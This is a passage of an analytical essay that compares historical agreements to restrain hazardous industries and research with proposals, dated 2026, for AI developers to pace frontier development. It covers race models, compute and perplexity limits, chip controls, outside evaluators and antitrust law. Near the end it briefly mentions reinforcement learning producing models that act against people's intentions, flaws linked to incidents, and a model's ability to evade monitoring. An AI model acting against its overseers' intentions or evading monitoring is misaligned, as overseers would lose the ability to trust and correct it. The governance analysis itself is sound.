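The government imposed the restraint. EPA effectively required catalytic converters on most new cars from the 1975 models onward, and lead ruins a converter. It also limited lead in petrol. Ethyl challenged that limit in court and lost in 1976. American use of lead additives fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, and PPG stopped making them in 1983.

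As the market for lead fuel additives shrank, it became more concentrated. By 1993 the world's two largest makers were Ethyl and the British company Octel. Ethyl then agreed to stop production and buy a limited supply from Octel, until the FTC made them loosen the terms. The FTC objected again when Octel bought another competitor (*In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Limited*). A fiercely critical history of the industry by Type Investigations (2000) describes how Octel and Ethyl went on selling the additive as the evidence of harm grew. In 2010 Octel, by then called Innospec, pleaded guilty in Britain to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials so that their country would keep buying it.

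Drivers in 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* reports that the United Nations campaign had to overcome resistance from lead producers and local oil dealers, among others.

The makers of lead additives resisted for much the same reason as the makers of methyl bromide. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol in other ways, but most of those would earn the additive companies nothing. Each government could also protect its own people from most of the harm by banning leaded petrol at home, without waiting for others. This helps to explain why rich countries could act without a treaty, and why poorer ones were left to act much later.

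By the late 1990s one factory, at Ellesmere Port in England, made most of the world's supply of tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. The British government could have closed the factory or restricted its exports, and users elsewhere would have had trouble replacing it quickly, but the government did neither. A single supplier makes it easier for a government to impose restraint, but it does not make the government or the supplier want it.

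These two industries are not fully independent examples. Great Lakes, the largest American maker of methyl bromide, was also Octel's parent company in the 1990s. According to CorpWatch's *Great Lakes Chemical Corporation*, Albemarle, another leading producer, began as part of Ethyl. Some of the resistance may therefore reflect the habits of a few related companies.

DuPont made both lead additives and CFCs, and its share of the two American markets was similar, at 38 per cent of lead additives in 1974 and 35 per cent of CFC-11 in 1986. It defended lead additives while regulators reduced the market for them, but came to support limits on CFCs once it expected to sell the replacements.

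### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The 39 members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva finished negotiating it in 1992, after more than a decade of talks. The following January, 130 states signed it within three days. It took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

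The negotiators faced an industry much larger than the CFC producers. Many chemicals that can be made into weapons are also used to make plastics, medicines, dyes and pesticides, so a ban that ignored ordinary factories would have been easy to evade. Inspectors might learn trade secrets in those factories, so companies had a reason to refuse them, as did Khrushchev, who saw inspectors as spies.

The main chemical industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan helped to design the inspection system for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients for the chemical weapons it used against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and the industry did not want to share the blame. Governments were also adding export controls that differed from country to country. If inspectors were going to come anyway, companies preferred to influence what the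 inspectors could see. They advised the diplomats in Geneva, publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and opened plants for trial inspections that showed which procedures were workable.

The resulting rules depend on how widely industry uses each chemical:

- Chemicals with almost no civilian use face the tightest limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them altogether, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
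- Chemicals with modest commercial uses require a declaration from any plant that handles more than a set amount, between one kilogram and one tonne a year. Inspectors must give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours.
- Chemicals that industry makes in bulk require a declaration above 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors must give 120 hours' notice and can normally stay for only 24 hours.

Companies must also declare plants that make large amounts of many other organic chemicals. They report to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For bulk chemicals they give a range instead of an exact amount, so the figures would be of limited use to a competitor.

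A government that suspects cheating can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member state. Under a compromise called "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but must try to answer their concerns in some other way. This weakens inspections, but it made them acceptable to companies and militaries with secrets to protect. No government demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW does more through routine inspections. In a normal year before the Covid-19 pandemic, it carried out about 240 among nearly 5,000 eligible industrial sites, or about one for every 20 sites.

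The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. From 2000, it banned trade between members and non-members in chemicals with modest commercial uses, a rule similar to the trade clause in the Montreal Protocol. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had once compiled the CFC producers' figures, estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States failed to ratify. It lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which the Senate did by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect.

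Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of weapons they had declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Several violations were grave. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Both cases involved governments, and the treaty's arrangements with companies have caused much less trouble.

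With 193 parties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong counterexample to the idea that only small groups can agree. It is a weaker one if measured by who held the weapons, because possession was very concentrated, although the ability to make them was widespread. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together 94 per cent of the total. The two had already made bilateral deals to exchange data and destroy most of their stocks, and the Soviet government had accepted the principle of mandatory inspections in 1987. The other members gave up little, since most had no chemical weapons and did not want any.

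The agreement probably succeeded because chemical weapons had little military value to most governments, companies would lose almost no business, and the OPCW could collect and check declarations. The OPCW's role fits the history of cartels, in which large groups usually needed an organisation to keep their members in agreement.

### A one-year pause in influenza research

Scientists have tried several more pauses since Asilomar. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue that the scientists of the 1970s were open to outsiders to a degree "thus far never replicated". They concede that more recent episodes seem to suggest scientists cannot regulate themselves, but do not accept that conclusion. The later pauses differ greatly in how many people could have broken them.

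Public alarm followed the news in late 2011 that two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily among mammals. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause several times and ended it after a year, but asked researchers working in the United States or with US funding to wait until the US government had settled its rules.

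No breach of the pause came to light. Influenza research is a large field, but only a few laboratories had the facilities and experience for these experiments, and their leaders signed. The NIH had funded the work of the two leading laboratories, and governments were already arguing over whether journals should publish it. These two laboratories also gave up little by pausing, because they had already finished their main experiments. Like the 1974 moratorium, the pause was short and involved few capable laboratories and a powerful funder. It was a success for a small group within a larger field.

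The disagreement about the risks continued after the pause ended. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The funder was now making the decision, and scientists were applying for exceptions much as strawberry growers had. The restriction affected 21 projects, although officials later let ten continue, and the government lifted it in December 2017.

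### Heritable gene editing and the breach of 2018

Far more people can edit human embryos, because the gene-editing method CRISPR lets thousands of laboratories alter DNA cheaply and fertility clinics around the world can handle embryos. In March 2015, 18 scientists and ethicists, among them Paul Berg and David Baltimore, urged researchers not to attempt changes that children would inherit. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it "irresponsible" to proceed before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus, though they did not call this a moratorium.

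In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had trained as a physicist and was not a leader in the field. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy, but none made the information public. Peer pressure among the first recombinant DNA laboratories had depended on people objecting openly, as Robert Pollack did when he telephoned Berg. In He's case some scientists objected privately, and he continued his work.

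He also claimed that his work met the conditions in existing guidance. In 2017 the American national academies had said that clinical trials might be acceptable in future under strict conditions. Few experts agreed with him, but he could make the claim because the guidance did not clearly prohibit such trials. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

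Restraint failed by the scientists' own standard, since they wanted no births at all and one group went ahead. Still, nobody else had announced such a birth by the end of 2025, which is remarkable for a technique that so many people could use. Much of the credit probably belongs to national laws, which forbid it in dozens of countries.

The number of parties therefore matters even apart from its effect on bargaining. Suppose each capable group has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in a given year, independently of the others. With ten groups, the chance that all of them comply is 99 per cent. With 1,000 groups, it is 37 per cent. For CFCs, one breach among 1,000 small producers would hardly matter, because the damage depends on total emissions. Where a single breach is enough to cause the harm, a large field needs much more reliable compliance from each member.

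Support for restraint has also come under commercial pressure. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing. Three professional and industry associations responded by calling for a ten-year international moratorium on its use.

### The call not to build mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from the mirror-image versions, which natural immune defences might not recognise. They asked researchers not to build such bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of the signers had been working toward making them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

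The signers made their call unusually early, when they thought that nobody could build a mirror-image bacterium for at least ten years, even with a large effort. No company was selling one, and no laboratory was close enough to building one to lose a lead by stopping. Participants in follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 mostly debated which preparatory research should also stop. Some scientists who work with mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, objected to limits on their own work. People agreed more easily to give up a distant goal that hardly anyone needed than to stop work already under way.

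The call not to make mirror-image bacteria shows that scientists can agree on a limit before a technology exists. Nobody can make these bacteria yet, so it is not yet known whether scientists would hold back once they could.

### Nine cases compared

The table puts the three main agreements beside the other cases.

| Case | Parties able to do it | Who accepted restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
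| Leaded petrol | One American maker at first, four by 1964; two companies led the world market by 1993 | No voluntary agreement to stop; governments imposed limits | Makers resisted; the last country stopped in 2021 |
| Methyl bromide | Three companies with 75% of production | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | Deadline of 2005 in rich countries, but exemption requests until 2025; some uses continue |
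| Test ban, 1963 | Four states, soon five | Three states, later more than 100 | The three stopped atmospheric tests; France and China did not until later |
| CFCs, 1987 | Fewer than half a dozen major producers, plus smaller ones | 46 signatories, later nearly 200 parties | Phase-out succeeded, with one large breach after 2012 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Four leading laboratories, with many about to follow | 11 signers, then the wider field | Held for seven months; no known breach |
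| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | A small number of specialised laboratories | 39 signers | Held for a year; no known breach |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Dozens of states, but two held 94% of declared stocks | 193 states | Members destroyed all declared stocks; a few governments cheated |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Probably thousands of laboratories | No formal agreement | One known breach, in 2018 |
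| Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | None yet | 38 signers | Not yet tested |

A success rate calculated from this table would mean very little. Restraint worked fairly promptly in four of the six cases with few capable parties, or 67 per cent. Two cases had many capable parties, if chemical weapons count as a large group. Restraint succeeded in both of these, or in only one if a single breach makes gene editing a failure. The success rate for large groups is therefore either 100 or 50 per cent, and whether they look better or worse than small groups depends on how gene editing is judged. Counting chemical weapons as a concentrated case, because of the two large stockpiles, would change the result again.

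More cases would help only if there were a great many. If small groups succeeded 70 per cent of the time and large groups 50 per cent, a researcher would need about 90 cases of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Choosing cases by their outcome is also still a problem. This section includes methyl bromide and leaded petrol because their makers resisted, and the chemical weapons treaty because so many states joined it. Nobody has a list of the hazardous activities for which restraint was never discussed.

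A few cases can still disprove a general rule. Methyl bromide and leaded petrol show that having few producers is not enough for prompt restraint, and the chemical weapons treaty shows that a large membership does not prevent it. Comparisons where much else was the same are more informative than the totals. Methyl bromide had fewer producers than CFCs under the same treaty but took far longer to phase out. DuPont had similar shares of two markets but behaved differently in them. In both comparisons, the companies' prospects of selling a replacement predict their behaviour better than concentration does. They cannot rule out that having few parties helps a little, or that it helps a great deal once the parties already want to stop.

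## What the cases imply for agreements among AI developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading AI developers should slow down together. The heads of two competitors, OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably, as Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). However, AI developers lack many of the conditions that made restraint easy to check or kept the sacrifice small in the earlier cases. Those agreements are therefore less encouraging precedents than they may look, even though few companies lead the field and some of their leaders are asking for limits.

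### Lessons that writers on AI draw from the past

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The United States proposed it while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, think the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would view a similar plan for AI the same way. They also think the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

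Critics of the nuclear comparison object that private companies lead AI development, that AI is harder to detect than a bomb programme and that it has far more uses. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it doesn't make a past success evidence that a similar agreement would work for AI.

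In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. They want every country to join, but they would start with only the United States and China on the governing council, because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. The three original parties to the 1963 test ban kept a similar privilege. Scher and colleagues also cite Asilomar as a precedent, although they would rely on legal bans and inspectors, whereas the biologists relied on one another. In their plan, concentration matters most among the makers of AI chips.

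In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that stated the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely go further. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

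The recombinant DNA moratorium supports part of this advice. James Watson turned against the moratorium partly because he could not tell when his experiments would start. But Finke points out that companies that expect a limit to expire on a fixed date can spend the time until then preparing to race.

### A model of the race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the best-known formal argument that fewer AI developers would be safer. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

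A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* is enmity: at 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners on safety counts for less.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader stays ahead only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much to the runner-up as overtaking, so *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join, and so does the highest level of safety the leader can choose without being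 overtaken.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses *c*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*e*]. If teams do not know even that, each chooses μ/(*ne*). Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of the three cases. With *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
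| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the reverse is true when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, which measures how much skill matters, is above about 7.3.

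The conditions for the reversal probably do not hold among today's leading developers. They release models that competitors can test, and some have begun to publish internal measurements, so the closest match is the bottom row of the table, where extra teams always add to the danger. The model also implies that openness about capabilities can increase risk, which is a problem for proposals that companies share data to check one another.

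Hatz describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues in which better safety research can increase the danger by encouraging companies to release less mature systems. In a hypothetical example, releasing an AI now carries a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and waiting a year would cut this to 5 per cent, so every company waits. If researchers then halve the risk of immediate release, a company that fears losing the race might accept 20 per cent and release at once, raising the actual risk from 5 to 20 per cent. Stafford and colleagues also find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

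None of this shows that a small group would find it easier to agree. In the 2013 model, the teams race only once and cannot make agreements. The model gives a reason to want restraint when there are many developers, but it doesn't show whether they could achieve it.

### The leading developers and those behind them

Few companies could build the most advanced models in late 2026. That September, AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over the proposed slowdown. The same four companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that month, along with Meta and the chip company Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By this count, there are about as few leading AI companies as there were major CFC producers or laboratories doing the first recombinant DNA work.

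All of these companies are American, and their lead is short. Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the danger, but that is longer than the American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If the American companies slowed to half their present speed and the Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. But Chinese developers might also slow down if they had less American work to learn from, and export controls on chips might hold them back. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an understanding with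 China.

The founders of the test ban could tolerate outsiders that were far behind, but AI companies are much less able to do so. A limit that covered only the American companies would be more like a CFC agreement without the trade restrictions, because customers could switch to any developer that kept improving its AI.

### Substitutes and profits

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements at a higher price. No AI company has an obvious equivalent incentive. For a company to have one, a safer model would have to earn more than the most capable one, and customers would have to be unable to buy the more capable one elsewhere.

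*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a weaker commercial incentive. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. Competition for staff may well spread safety practices that cost little, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its best product.

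Some of these companies also have more to lose from an agreement to restrain their technology. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

A company in the lead might still profit from a limit that held every company in its current position or kept newcomers out. If so, its support for restraint would be sincere in the same way as DuPont's support for CFC limits in 1986, and its competitors would have the same reason to be suspicious as European CFC producers did.

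### Checking compliance

Governments could detect nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away and count tonnes of CFCs. AI training is harder to monitor because, like an underground nuclear test, it takes place out of sight and leaves few traces that outsiders can recognise. The most common proposal is to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

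The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to capability when training methods improve quickly. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. A limit at 10²⁶ would therefore not have covered some models it was meant to cover. Scher and colleagues propose a limit 100 times lower and would also restrict research on better algorithms, since no limit on operations can stop algorithms from improving.

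Inspectors inside the companies could see more. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators. A company may fear that evaluators will learn its training methods, much as Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that negotiators can find rules that protect trade secrets, although that took years and the industry's help.

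### Chips as a separate layer

Advanced chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than AI model development. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, which gives that market an HHI of 10,000. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Hatz found that several writers want to use this bottleneck the way governments have used their control over uranium and plutonium, by supplying only those who accept the rules.

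Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who wanted to break the limit would have to gather many more chips and risk discovery.

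Stanley Cohen controlled the plasmid pSC101 much as chip companies control chips, and he used that control to set conditions. But he wanted restraint, whereas chip companies earn more when AI developers expand. A few governments could use control over chips as leverage, but they may choose not to, just as Britain chose not to use its factory for lead additives as leverage.

The leverage may also weaken. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments wait, the more chips will be in circulation and the more likely other suppliers are to emerge. More efficient algorithms have a similar effect, because they let developers do more with the chips they already own.

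No funder in AI has the position that the National Institutes of Health had in American biology. The leading AI companies raise money from many investors and customers, most of whom want growth.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended perplexity as a common measure for limits on AI (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Under the proposal, companies would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although this showed competitors where the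 company stood.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safeguards improved (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). On the same day Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

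Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he identified three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these weaknesses in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The most basic weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

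Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter, but it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick or a real improvement.

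The third weakness is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. After 1963 the nuclear powers also shifted to what was still permitted, underground testing, which produced much less fallout. If Kaplan is right, AI companies would instead be shifting to the more dangerous kind of training.

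Data from models that anyone can download give a rough idea of how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. That is a large reduction, but the estimate comes from years when companies could improve both stages. If a limit closed one stage, they would probably put more effort into the other.

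Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Those methods could leak to outsiders, or allow a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended. They still support the proposal, as long as a third party judges compliance, because even a flawed standard would give companies something to improve. Kaplan would add measures of a model's final capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

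The small number of companies has clearly helped them communicate. Within two weeks, two rivals had published figures that both had kept secret, much as CFC producers once pooled their production data. But the companies have only exchanged measurements and proposals, not adopted a common limit. They also still disagree about what to measure, a problem the Montreal Protocol solved by weighting each chemical by the damage it did. Anthropic's delay is closer to Paul Berg's lone postponement in 1971, which gave his rivals a chance to get ahead.

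### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow down may be violating American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. In September, users sued four AI companies, claiming that they broke this law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Such an agreement could harm paying subscribers if it leaves them with weaker models than competition would have produced.

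The features that would help a small group of AI companies agree on safety would also help them fix prices. This puts them at a legal disadvantage, because regulators have reason to be suspicious. None of the three historical agreements faced this difficulty in the same form. Governments negotiated the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, and the scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium were not selling a product together.

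Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

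Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance instead, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court decision as an obstacle. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A shared testing standard would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay better products.

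Companies can avoid some of this legal risk by setting their own limits without an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories "individually" adopt common limits. But a company that acts separately has less assurance that its competitors will do the same. A law that imposed the limits would solve both problems. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

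### Who would set the limits

Even a legal agreement among a few companies would give them great power over a technology that affects everyone. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the person proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning. The White House accord does little to answer this objection. It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

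OpenAI credits competition with preventing a concentration of power in the same statement where it calls for limits. These two aims conflict. With fewer developers, each might find restraint easier, and if the race model is right, the race would be less dangerous. But each would also have more influence over what governments and the public know, as the makers of CFCs and lead additives did.

An agreement between governments would not remove the problem. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course is worse. Hatz notes a related criticism, that plans relying on a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without it.

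As at Asilomar, the people setting limits on AI developers might stand to gain from the work they were limiting. One way to reduce this conflict of interest is to have people outside the companies set the rules and check compliance. Independent evaluators would do part of that work, but as long as companies choose them and can end their access, they will have less authority than the international inspectors who visit chemical plants.
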